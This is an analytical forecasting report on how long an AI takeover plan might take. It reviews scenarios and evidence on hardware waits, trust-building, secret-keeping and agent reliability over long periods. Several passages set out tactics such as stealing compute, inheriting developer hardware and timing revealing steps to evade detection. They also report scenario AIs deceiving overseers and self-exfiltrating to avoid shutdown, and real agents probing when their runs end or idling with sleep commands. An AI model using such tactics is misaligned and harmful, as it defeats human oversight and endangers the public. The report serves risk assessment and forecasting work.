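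In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan distinguished early adoption of a technology from *adaptation*, the reorganization of work around it. He expects adaptation to take decades and said it had not really started even in software engineering. Coding and debugging were only about a third of software engineers' work, so by Amdahl's law, instant coding would save at most about a third of their time, provided the rest of the job stayed the same.

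The framework is meant to hold "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. This is weaker than the 2025 claim that the argument would survive any acceleration in methods. Narayanan still denies that a laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, and gives the example of medical treatments, whose clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years. Alexander predicts that AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, and treats this as the main disagreement. He expects growth to become very fast but remain continuous. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, summarizes two case studies from August 2026 with the title "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". The weak judgment that METR found in November supports this conclusion, but METR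 also measured fast gains elsewhere, so it remains unclear how soon such a loop could begin.

Events have given less support to the idea that AI systems have to earn control. Narayanan said in a keynote that the accuracy of models released over about two years rose dramatically, while their reliability, which includes whether they succeed consistently at the same task, improved by only five or ten percentage points. Organizations that demanded a record of reliability would have held back. Yet Narayanan also describes many companies that rushed to automate their processes and then ran into problems, such as an agent deleting live business data, which it could do only because someone had already given it access. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says such use has mostly bypassed institutions.

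Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that companies learn from such failures and become more careful, as their theory predicts. That added care protects the economy well enough when the first failures are small. But for a catastrophe forecast, it is more useful to estimate when the least cautious organization with enough power would hand over access, which could be years before the typical one does.

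## The view that a capable system avoids most waits

Another view is that most waits come from how humans do a task. People who need processors order them and wait for delivery, and people who need authority spend years earning it. A sufficiently capable AI system might reach the same goals in another way. If so, the waits in one plan would be weak evidence of how long a better plan takes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made an early version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter he drafted in 2006 and published in 2008. He estimated that an extremely capable AI could gain decisive physical power in about a week.

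### A takeover in about a week

Yudkowsky imagines an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person. It does a year of human thinking in about 32 seconds, so planning takes almost no calendar time. Nearly all the elapsed time is spent waiting for outside services, such as couriers. He guesses that the total is about a week from when the AI can first work out how proteins fold.

The AI would use that week to obtain what he calls "rapid infrastructure", meaning tools that can act on the physical world quickly and on a large scale. After that, events would move at the AI's own speed. It would not need an army, blackmail or economic pressure, so it would avoid the waits they involve. By Amdahl's law, faster thinking could hardly shorten the original week, but aiming for rapid infrastructure prevents further waits in later steps.

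He does not treat the week as a minimum. At that speed, it contains more than 19,000 years of thinking, and he suspects he would come up with a better plan in that time. One of his suggestions is to pay for a faster courier. If something blocks one route, the AI chooses another.

Yudkowsky (2006) bases his confidence that other routes exist on human history. He criticizes the idea that intelligence is no match for guns or money, since people invented both. Early humans defeated lions without impressive claws or teeth. On this reasoning, a forecaster who makes "earn a billion dollars" a step in an AI's plan assumes that the AI will compete on human terms.

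The estimate is hard to test because it relies partly on routes that nobody has thought of. Kelly's objection also applies, since 19,000 years of thought cannot supply a measurement that no one has made. A week would leave time for very few experiments to get a new physical technology working. The scenario's starting point has also turned out to be a poor signal, since AlphaFold reached it years ago without any of the general abilities the scenario requires, and no takeover followed.

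Yudkowsky's purpose also differed from a forecaster's. He recommends that designers assume an AI will have absolute power, because a design that is safe only while the AI is weak is a bad design. A forecaster needs to estimate what is likely, so the week is more useful as a lower bound than as a central estimate.

### Four ways to avoid a wait

A planner can avoid a wait in at least four ways, even without superhuman speed. The hardware order from the first section, which takes six months to arrive, can illustrate all four.

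With *substitution*, the planner replaces the slow step with a different one that has the same result. Instead of buying processors, an AI system could break into a data center that already has them. This removes the six-month wait, but the plan now requires skill at breaking into data centers. Taking money instead of earning it is also substitution, and a later section covers how much AI systems could take.

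In *parallel attempts*, a system orders from, say, ten suppliers and uses whichever delivery comes first. As with approvals, this helps only if the waiting times vary.

A third way is *inheritance*, or using what others have already waited for. An AI developer may have spent years building data centers, raising money and gaining its customers' trust. A system that runs inside the company starts with access to some of each, because the waiting happened before the plan began. This is also why the ten-year track record in the previous section required less waiting when trust carried over from older models.

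*Persuasion* can shorten waits that depend on somebody's decision. A supplier might agree to move an order to the front of the queue, or an official might grant approval the same day. It helps much less when the wait depends on a physical process, since a factory already running at full speed cannot produce faster even if its manager wants it to.

### Large numbers instead of superhuman skill

In his 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could overpower humanity without being smarter than people, because there could be so many of them. In his example, around 2036 a developer builds the first AI that can do any job a person can do remotely. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so the computing power used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more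 than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could find ways to run more copies on the same hardware. Karnofsky thinks this could quickly bring their number into the billions.

His case relies heavily on AI systems being given resources and authority by humans. Companies would create the copies because they were profitable, and might let them operate robots or make important business decisions. If the AI systems needed property of their own, human allies could rent or buy it for them.

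With so many workers, the total labor in a plan would hardly affect how long it takes. If 300 million copies could share a century of human work perfectly, each would be busy for about 2.4 seconds. Real plans don't divide that well, so the elapsed time would come from steps that must happen in sequence and from any waits the copies could not avoid.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, doubted that people would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new AI workers who appeared within about a year, or that the workers would be very useful outside certain sectors. The critic still found an AI takeover plausible and did not think it required so many workers. But if managers could not find work for them, the workers would not gain much authority, and the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would again make the system wait.

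The AI systems in Karnofsky's Cold Takes scenario also wait on purpose. They mostly behave well until they see a chance to win, and their numbers and power grow in the meantime. Karnofsky does not estimate how long the wait would last.

### How long written scenarios allow

Two later scenarios give dates. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company whose most advanced system, Agent-5, starts work there in November 2027. In the version where the company refuses to slow down, Agent-5 quickly persuades the company's oversight committee to give it more autonomy. Within a few months it is a trusted adviser to most senior US officials. The United States and China then set up special economic zones without the usual regulations. Factories there make a million robots a month by the end of 2028, and the takeover comes in mid-2030.

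The persuasion in this story is fairly ordinary. The writers think the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because many of the people involved already want to believe it is safe. Other waits in the story are shorter than usual but remain. New medicines still pass through the US drug regulator, at a speed the writers call unprecedented but "excruciatingly slow". Factories convert to new products about five times faster than they did in the Second World War, which the writers call a reasonable but very uncertain guess.

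In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), three American companies are close rivals, and the US government orders one of them to shut down a system called Agent-4. Agent-4 spreads copies of itself online on November 5, 2027, and offers its services to leaders in several dozen countries. By the end of the month, more than a dozen countries have rejected American conditions and begun using Agent-4. After a drone attack brings the world close to war, the AI systems secretly agree to divide up outer space, and governments sign a public treaty that limits AI development. Enforcing the treaty requires new chips, which take nearly a year to make.

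| Wait | Kokotajlo and colleagues | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Weeks for the developer's leaders, and a few months for most senior officials | Less than a month before more than a dozen governments use the AI for minor tasks |
| Money | None at first, since the developer pays; investors add trillions of dollars in 2028 | None described, since governments provide the computing power |
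| Hardware | About a year to reach a million robots a month | Nearly a year to make enough new chips |
| Institutions | Governments waive regulations in special zones during 2028 | Less than a month from the drone attack to a signed treaty |
| Whole plan | About two and a half years, ending in a takeover | About 15 months, ending in a secret deal |

In both scenarios, people and governments hold things up for much less time than factories do. This is almost the reverse of the previous section, where organizations were among the slowest parts of the process. If these scenarios are right, the wait for hardware deserves the most attention.

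The table's two columns are only partly independent evidence, because both scenarios come from the AI Futures Project, and Daniel Kokotajlo is the lead author of the first and helped choose the events of the second. The durations are judgments, and the writers disagree about some of them. Kokotajlo wrote that the upheaval in the 2026 scenario felt "a bit too fast", although he takes it seriously because similar things often happen in the role-playing exercises his group runs. Both scenarios also involve AI systems that are far better than people at many kinds of work, so they provide little evidence about how well a system with a horizon of 2,000 hours, the standard in the November 2025 forecast, could avoid the same waits.

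### Conquest as a precedent

Kokotajlo had earlier looked for historical evidence that a small group can gain power quickly. His 2020 AI Impacts post, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, is about three European commanders of the early 16th century. In a talk the same year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he explained that he was responding to what he considered a simplistic model of military takeover, in which a group has to become stronger than everyone else combined before it can take over.

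The campaigns were short. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 and entered the Inca capital a year later. Afonso de Albuquerque set out to control the main ports of the Indian Ocean trade for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, and had largely succeeded by 1513.

Cortés and Pizarro avoided several of the waits discussed here. Cortés did not wait for permission and sailed even though the governor of Cuba had tried to cancel his commission. Native allies made up the great majority of his army, so he did not have to spend years raising one himself. Pizarro captured an emperor whose subjects still obeyed him, and could therefore use authority that the Incas had built up over generations.

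The most common objection is that disease explains much of the Spanish success in the Americas. Kokotajlo replies that disease played no part in Afonso's success. This is fair, although Afonso seized ports and did not conquer an empire on land. Another difficulty is that Cortés needed people who were ready to turn against the Aztecs. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, treats defection as one of the main themes of the empire's history. An AI system could not count on finding such deep divisions. Gardiner also points out that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and belittled the native population, so their accounts may give the Spaniards too much credit.

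All three cases are also successes, and many other expeditions failed. Even Pizarro's quick victory followed long preparation. He first sailed down the coast in 1524 and returned to Spain for a royal license before the invasion. Inca resistance then continued until 1572. A forecaster who counts only the time from 1532 to 1533 leaves out most of the waiting.

Kokotajlo cautions that he is not a historian and that one set of cases proves nothing about AI, though his overall opinion had not changed after he read more history. The conquests are reasonable evidence that a small group can use other people's armies and institutions instead of building its own. But they took years, so they don't support Yudkowsky's figure of a week.

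### What a shortcut costs

A faster route usually takes more skill or attracts more attention. If it takes more skill, AI systems become able to use it later, and this delay can cancel out the time saved.

Current systems could probably order the hardware today, and the processors would arrive in June 2027. If breaking into a data center would take a skilled person 400 hours, AI systems on the current trend will reach the necessary horizon, at 50% success, in December 2027, six months after the delivery. The break-in would be faster than the order only if it took less than about 127 hours of skilled work. A failed break-in might end the whole plan, in which case a 50% chance of success would be too low. At 80% success, the limit falls to about 25 hours.

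The general rule follows from the doubling time. If a plan already needs a longer horizon than current systems have, then

largest worthwhile increase in work = 2^(wait avoided ÷ doubling time)

| Wait avoided | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times the work | 1.1 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 2 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 4 times |
| 3 years | about 1,000 times | 64 times |

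Shortcuts are therefore much more useful for avoiding long waits than short ones. Suppose a plan takes 2,000 hours of work and three years of waiting, with a capability date of August 2028 and an arrival date of August 2031. A second plan takes 16 times as much work but involves no waiting. AI systems could carry it out from October 2029, nearly two years before the first plan would finish (not counting the time spent working). The forecast should use whichever plan finishes first, so a long wait affects the date much less when a shortcut exists.

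This calculation assumes that the trend continues and that working hours measure difficulty. It would give a capability date that is much too early for a shortcut that takes few working hours but is very hard, such as winning over a hostile person. Shortcuts are also less likely in the earliest possible plans, because the first system that can manage the slow route will have little of the extra skill that a harder route needs.

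A system that avoids a wait may also have to accept a greater risk of failure. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 and its ally estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over. They could gather more resources first, but an American rival with more computing power would soon surpass them, so they act at once.

Inheriting hardware looks easier, since it requires no theft and need not attract attention, but a system that uses its developer's hardware also works under its developer's supervision. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027, when people could still switch it off. It prefers to follow most of the rules and build up its position, because it cares more about succeeding than about succeeding soon. The takeover comes two and a half years later, so much of the waiting in the story is voluntary. Waiting makes sense only if the system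 expects to stay undetected and ahead of its rivals for that long.

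## The view that a long wait makes a plan harder

On a fourth view, a plan gets harder the longer it lasts, even when the agent has nothing to do. Agent-5 in the 2025 scenario waits two and a half years for a safer moment, and it has to keep its aim, recognize the moment when it comes and avoid a shutdown before then. The two-hour application with a six-month approval would likewise be harder than an ordinary two-hour task. The agent might lose track of the plan, it might never have learned to handle results that arrive late, or somebody might stop it before the approval came.

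### Keeping track of time

A language model has no internal clock, so it has to infer how much time has passed from the text it receives, such as timestamps in a log. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested how well agents do this. They took 222 tasks from 18 existing sets, ranging from exam questions to automated research, and added an instruction to work for a full period, such as 20 minutes. Each agent did every task three times in fresh sessions, and the requested period usually rose fourfold from one run to the next. A timer that the agent could not access recorded how long each run lasted.

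OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did so in only 4%. Astra typically missed by a factor of 1.2 and Fable by a factor of 2.9. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the time requested. On the longest request for each task, it stopped early in 89% of runs, typically after about a third of the requested time. The difference persisted when the researchers ran each model in the other company's agent software, so it comes mainly from the models.

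Agents that finished on time did not always work until then. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish its work and then ran a sleep command. A user who had asked for an hour of work would object, but a plan with long waits needs an agent that can stop and resume at a chosen time. Sleeping through time the agent needed would be worse. The tests give little evidence of whether this happened, since nearly two-thirds of tasks received the same score at the longest requested time as at the shortest.

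A clock makes up for much of the agents' poor sense of time. When a tool reported the elapsed time, agents could state the length of a finished run almost exactly. They also did well with an ordinary transcript, but when the researchers removed timestamps and similar clues, the typical error rose to a factor of about 2.6 for Fable and Astra, and 5.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Any computer can supply the date, so a poor sense of time should rarely ruin a six-month plan. However, the tests covered much shorter periods. Only four tasks had requests longer than 8.3 hours, and none exceeded 60 hours.

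Acting on the date is a separate skill from knowing it. TicToc, a test by Cheng and colleagues, measures whether agents consider the age of their information when deciding whether to look it up again. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko report that agents kept failing even when they had timestamps. This matters when an agent resumes after six months, because its notes about a supplier's prices may be intact but out of date. The program that wakes the agent could require it to check every important fact again, which would add a little work at each restart.

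### Months of simulated time

Backlund and Petersson built *Vending-Bench* (2025) to test whether agents stay coherent over long periods. The agent runs a simulated vending machine business. It orders goods by email, waits for deliveries and tells a second agent when to restock the machine. Each decision is simple, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that runs exceed 20 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Every model tested went wrong in some runs because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops.

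The shortest run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet lasted about 18 simulated days. The model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so its instructions to restock the machine failed. It looked for a support team that did not exist, gave notice that the business was closing and later sent an "emergency" email about unauthorized fees. The same model managed the business well in its best run, so one mistake about a delivery probably did more damage here than any general lack of business skill.

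Models have improved greatly since Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024, but they still struggle with harder versions of the problem. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark from October, has agents supply a network of vending machines from a shared warehouse and pay for a site visit with every restock. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a rule-based inventory program. However, that program was made for this kind of work, and the task combines delays with other difficulties, such as deciding which machine needs which goods. The result shows that current agents can do badly at running a business with slow deliveries, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from the delays.

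Time in these tests is simulated. The program can skip instantly from an order to its delivery, and the agent resumes with the same model, software and passwords. A test can therefore show whether an agent reasons correctly about a month's delay, but not whether it would still have a working account after a real month.

### Ten days of real time

There is much less evidence from real elapsed time. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Salesforce that worked on one project for ten days while a person checked in once a day. Its task was to reproduce a published result about reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The main agent woke 211 times and lost its working context 47 times, but it kept track of the project and reproduced the result.

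The agent saved everything important outside its context. An ordinary clock program started a fresh session, which read the saved files, applied rules set in advance, acted and updated the files. The session chose when the next one would start, and the software would not let it stop until it had saved its state. If the journal of events was newer than the last saved summary, the next session used the journal instead of the summary.

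The saved records also changed how later sessions behaved. When a subordinate agent stopped watching a job that was still running, an expensive machine could sit idle until the next wake-up. After the first mistake, a warning was added to every subordinate's instructions. After the second, the software began to prevent subordinates from doing this, and the problem did not return.

Nijkamp and colleagues built the system they describe and call the project an existence proof. The agent also referred 25 questions to the person in charge, and nine decisions were ones only that person could make. An AI system carrying out a catastrophe plan without human help would have no one to ask.

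At the pace their figures imply, a six-month project would involve about 860 losses of context. If each had an illustrative one-in-a-thousand chance of losing something essential, the plan would get through all of them only 42% of the time. But an agent waiting for a permit does not need to wake 20 times a day. With one restart a week, its chance of getting through six months would be 97%. This favors the view that a quiet wait is close to a pure delay, while six months of regular correspondence would be considerably harder.

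Good notes also preserve mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically came 18% of the way through a run, and the visible failure followed much later. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error was available before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In one run, for example, an agent messaged the wrong colleague and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply.

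That run lasted 22 minutes, but in a six-month wait the same mistake could go unnoticed until the end, because it is normal not to hear from a slow office. An agent could catch the mistake early by asking the office to confirm that the application had arrived. Planning this check in advance matters more than having a longer memory, since an agent that perfectly remembered the wrong address would still keep waiting.

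### Skills that depend on slow results

Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America, summarizing a report by MIT Technology Review, notes that the method is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

Slow confirmation limits how many times a developer can try, learn and try again. A developer has time for more than 50,000 rounds of attempts a year if each round takes ten minutes to judge, but only two if each takes six months. Running thousands of copies of a model allows more attempts per round, but not more rounds. By the time the first result arrived, newer models would also have surpassed the one tested.

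Long waits also slow measurement. Testing how the newest agents handle a real six-month wait takes at least six months. Forecasters are therefore likely to have good measurements of what new systems can do in a day, but only old or simulated evidence of what they can do over half a year.

The November tests by Kinniment and colleagues suggest that AI systems still lag behind experts when feedback is unclear and slow. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

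Neither result shows that waiting itself causes the difficulty. A philosopher can judge an argument the same afternoon, so models may struggle with such arguments because good judgment is hard to define. Feedback on a hardware delivery comes late, but it is clear because the processors either arrive in June or they do not.

Other evidence leaves the same question open because it concerns whether anyone can check the work rather than how long the check takes. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed attempts in 2025 and found that agents struggled when they lacked clear feedback loops and when they had to seek out information themselves. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

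A cleaner experiment would train two groups of agents on the same task with equally clear feedback, but delay the feedback for one group. Until someone runs that experiment, a forecaster has little basis for adding a fixed penalty for slow feedback. Developers can also replace some slow experience with simulation. Simulation should work fairly well for deliveries and accounts, where the rules are simple, but less well for predicting whether a particular official will trust an agent after months of contact.

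### Errors per working hour

Even a well-trained agent can make a mistake that ends the plan. The half-life formula used earlier comes from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025). It assumes a constant error rate, so the chance of success falls with task length as in radioactive decay, with the time horizon as the half-life. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

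One reason to expect this pattern is that a long task has many steps, and failing any one of them means failing the task. Under the model, an agent can be highly reliable only on much shorter tasks. Its horizon at 90% success is about a seventh of its horizon at 50%, and its horizon at 99% is about a seventieth. If horizons double every 3.6 months, agents would reach 99% reliability on a given task about 22 months after they reached 50%. A plan that allows only one attempt may have to wait until agents are 99% reliable.

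People did not fit the model as well. About half of METR's human testers succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half. Under the model, that implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but more than 20% succeeded. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier errors. Differences in ability among the testers could also explain the pattern, since the strongest would make up more of the successes on long tasks.

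A mixture of easy and hard tasks could also explain the falling error rate that Ord later reported for AI agents in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* avoids this ambiguity by comparing repeated runs. If the error rate is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task. A falling rate would make the double success rarer, and a rising rate would make it more common.

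No model in METR's data showed clear evidence of a falling rate. Pairs of runs done at different times pointed to a rising rate for the five leading models tested on the original 170 tasks. The evidence from the larger set was weaker. Three of five leading models showed a rising rate in such pairs, and none of ten did when the analysis used all pairs but only tasks with measured human times. The test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every task length, which these data cannot confirm.

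A constant rate is still a reasonable starting point, although it may be too optimistic for long stretches of uninterrupted work.

### Interruptions per calendar day

An extension of Ord's model can include a second hazard rate for events that might end the plan while the agent waits:

chance of survival = exp(−*aW* − *bE*)

Here *W* is the working time in hours and *E* is the elapsed time in days. The rate of fatal errors per working hour is *a*, which equals 0.693 divided by the time horizon. The rate of interruptions per day is *b*, which covers discovery, a lost account, the withdrawal of the model and anything else that can happen on a day without work. Both rates are constant, and the two kinds of failure are independent.

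Nobody has measured *b* for a plan of this kind. Suppose interruptions alone would end half of all such plans within a year, so the "interruption half-life" is one year and *b* is about 0.0019 per day. With a 40-hour time horizon, the two-hour application has a 97% chance of success if only errors can make it fail. Adding the six-month wait lowers that chance to 68%.

Under these assumptions, the wait adds as much risk as 20 hours of work, so the step is about as risky as a 22-hour task. A forecaster who ignored the wait would treat the step as a two-hour task, and one who counted the wait as work would treat it as a task of about 1,000 hours. The same wait is equivalent to more hours of work for a more capable agent. If the agent has a 400-hour horizon, the wait adds as much risk as 200 hours of work, because the agent's risk per hour of work is lower and the risk from waiting is unchanged.

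This affects the choice between plans. Suppose a slow plan takes 20 hours of work spread over a year, and a fast plan takes 60 hours within 30 days.

| Time horizon | Interruption half-life | Slow plan succeeds | Fast plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 3 years | 56% | 35% |
| 40 hours | 1 year | 35% | 33% |
| 40 hours | 6 months | 18% | 32% |
| 400 hours | 3 years | 77% | 88% |
| 400 hours | 1 year | 48% | 85% |

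With a one-year interruption half-life, the two plans are about equally good for an agent with a 40-hour horizon. If the horizon is ten times longer, the fast plan is much better. In general, a faster plan is safer if the extra hours of work it requires, divided by the agent's time horizon, are less than the days it saves, divided by the interruption half-life.

In the one-year case, the slow plan could not have more than a 50% chance of success, even if the agent never made an error. For an 80% chance, an error-free agent would have to finish within about 117 days. A forecaster who requires a high success rate may therefore have to rule out some slow plans instead of giving them a later arrival date. Several attempts would improve the odds if they were independent, but discovering one would probably alert defenders to the others.

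A constant interruption rate fits model retirement less well than it fits some other dangers, because developers usually announce the retirement date in advance, which makes it a deadline rather than a random accident. The deadline can come quickly. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for software developers in July 2025, less than five months after its release. An agent could leave notes for a successor, but a newer model might have different aims and refuse to continue the plan. An AI system with its own copy of the model on hardware it controlled would not face this deadline.

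Agents may already be paying attention to such limits. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a 2026 investigation by Von Arx and colleagues into agents that apparently came from internal runs at OpenAI. The agents used an external "heartbeat" signal to probe when their runs would end and public wikis to share information between runs. Sharing notes could help a plan outlast any single run, but it also creates evidence that someone can find.

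### How long groups keep secrets

Discovery can also come from human helpers. In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes proposed a formula for the chance that someone inside a group exposes its secret:

chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−*t* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*))

Here *t* is the time in years, *N* is the number of people who know the secret, and *p* is the yearly chance that any one of them gives it away. Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that had come out. His lowest estimate, about four in a million, came from the US National Security Agency's surveillance program, which he treated as a secret that 30,000 people kept for six years. A scandal over forensic evidence at the FBI, which involved about 500 people over six years, gave an estimate 60 times higher.

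At the lowest rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of exposure, and about 125 could keep it for a century. Taken literally, the formula makes the risk from a handful of accomplices almost negligible, at 0.004% for ten people over one year at the lowest rate and about 0.25% at the highest.

There are good reasons not to take the estimate literally. All three secrets came out, and leaving out secrets that lasted makes people look less discreet than they are. Counting everyone who worked for an organization makes people look more discreet, since many of them knew nothing they could reveal. A helper who learned that a plan would kill millions of people would also have a much stronger reason to report it than an employee in an ordinary scandal.

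The formula also covers only exposure by those involved in the plan. A bank can notice an odd payment, or a network administrator unusual traffic, without anyone confessing. For a plan with few human helpers, these outside checks probably contribute more to *b* than leaks do.

The formula does not fit copies of an AI system well either, because it treats each member of the group as an independent risk, and copies of one model tend to behave alike. A question that made one copy reveal the plan might work on all of them, and if a question failed on one copy, asking a thousand others might add little.

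### Reducing the cost of a wait

An agent can lower many of these risks by planning for them. The ten-day project, for example, used written records and scheduled restarts. Using fewer accomplices reduces leaks, but the agent may lose human help that shortens other waits.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that restarting an agent from an earlier saved state can make it repeat actions it has already carried out, including payments. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough to fix only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In most of the others, the mistake was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

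Reordering a plan's steps may help most against discovery. Suppose a plan includes two six-month waits and one step that could reveal it, and that after this step the chance of staying hidden halves every year. The plan has a 50% chance of staying hidden through both waits if the revealing step comes first, and a 71% chance if it comes between them. If it comes last, the waits add no risk of discovery.

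An order for processors might attract no attention for months, since many companies place similar orders, but the owner of stolen money can notice the loss on the first day. A forecaster estimating the risk of discovery should therefore count only the days after the first step that could arouse suspicion. The risks of losing an account or a model start on the day the plan begins.

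## How fast trust can be gained

A supplier can estimate when processors will arrive, but nobody can say in advance when a colleague will trust someone enough to share access to a system. The scenarios discussed earlier allow weeks or months for gaining trust, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI systems to need a long record of reliable work first.

How much AI could shorten the wait depends on what makes people trust someone. If they need hours of contact, an AI system can offer as many as the other person has time for. If they need a record of good results, it can build one as fast as people can check the work. But it can't shorten the wait if they want to have known someone for a year first.

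### Hours spent together

The University of Kansas' *How to make friends?* (2018) describes two studies in which Jeffrey Hall, a communication researcher, tried to measure how many hours it takes to make a friend. In the first, 355 adults who had moved in the previous six months each described one person they had met since. The second followed 112 first-year students, who reported three times during the semester on two people they had just met. Hall concluded that it takes 40 to 60 hours together to become casual friends, 80 to 100 to become friends and more than 200 to become good friends.

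The two groups differed a lot, as Simply Psychology's *How many hours does it take to make a friend?* reports.

| Relationship | Adults who had moved | First-year students |
|---|---|---|
| Casual friend | 94 hours | 43 hours |
| Friend | 164 hours | 57 hours |
| Good or best friend | 219 hours | 119 hours |

The students reached 119 hours within three weeks, or nearly six hours a day. Simply Psychology puts the average person's socializing at 41 minutes a day. An adult who spent all of that on one new acquaintance would need 320 days to reach 219 hours. A similar degree of closeness can therefore take three weeks or most of a year, which suggests that calendar time matters little by itself. An AI system could be available at any hour, but the other person still has to sleep and work. Running more copies of the system could increase the number of friendships it forms, but wouldn't make each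 one form faster.

People spend more time with those they already like, so Hall's figures do not prove that the hours create the friendship. The adults reported their hours from memory, and some of those hours probably came after the friendship had formed. Both studies also left out relationships that failed. The kind of contact also mattered. Hours spent working together predicted less closeness, and small talk was associated with a decline in it. *How does self-investment influence intimate relationships?* cites a study in which strangers developed intimacy in 45 minutes.

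Most plans need less than friendship. A clerk can approve an application from a stranger, and a company can hire a contractor after one interview. Hall's hours are more relevant to a plan that needs personal loyalty, such as one that relies on a helper to keep a secret.

Such a relationship also needs upkeep. *Absence makes the heart grow fonder*, a study of phone calls, notes that friendships weaken quickly without regular contact. People partly made up for a long gap by talking longer the next time. If a helper expects 15 minutes of conversation a day, a six-month wait for hardware requires about 46 hours of work, more than the 40-hour task horizon of current systems. The work comes in short pieces, but each conversation has to be consistent with the earlier ones. This somewhat supports the view that long waits make a plan harder.

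### Two years inside xz Utils

The best-documented case of someone slowly earning trust in order to abuse it comes from open-source software, which anyone can read and propose changes to. xz Utils is a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan worked on it helpfully for over two years, then hid a back door that would have let the attacker run commands on other people's computers. The dates below come from *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

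| Date | Months since first patch | Event |
|---|---|---|
| October 29, 2021 | 0 | Jia Tan sends a harmless first patch (a proposed change) |
| February 7, 2022 | 3 | The project accepts a change with Jia Tan's address as author |
| April to June 2022 | 6 to 8 | Unknown accounts complain about slow progress and ask for a new maintainer |
| June 29, 2022 | 8 | The maintainer, Lasse Collin, calls Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer" |
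| December 30, 2022 | 14 | Jia Tan adds changes directly, without needing Collin to accept them |
| March 18, 2023 | 17 | Jia Tan builds a release of the software |
| February 24, 2024 | 28 | Jia Tan publishes the altered release |
| March 28, 2024 | 29 | The programmer Andres Freund discovers the back door |

*Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) dates some of these steps differently and puts Jia Tan's first release in December 2022. On either account, Jia Tan took only about half of the operation's total time to gain direct access. Jia Tan spent the next 14 months doing routine maintenance, taking over more of the project's infrastructure and preparing the attack. Przymus and Durieux think the attacker timed the final step to fit upcoming releases of two major Linux systems, so some of this wait was probably voluntary.

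Nobody outside the operation knows how many hours it took, so any figure is an estimate. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts over 500 patches by Jia Tan across several projects. If each took two to four hours, including discussion, the total would be 1,000 to 2,000 hours. In *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, Bachmeyer (2024) provisionally found that about 85% of Jia Tan's changes fell within the same five hours of the day. As a rough check, one person working those five hours every weekday until the altered release would have spent about 3,000 hours.

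The estimated working time is therefore 1,000 to 3,000 hours, compared with about 4,600 hours for a full-time employee over the same 28 months. The true figure could be higher if several people shared the account. Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, raises that possibility because the malicious changes came at unusual times of day.

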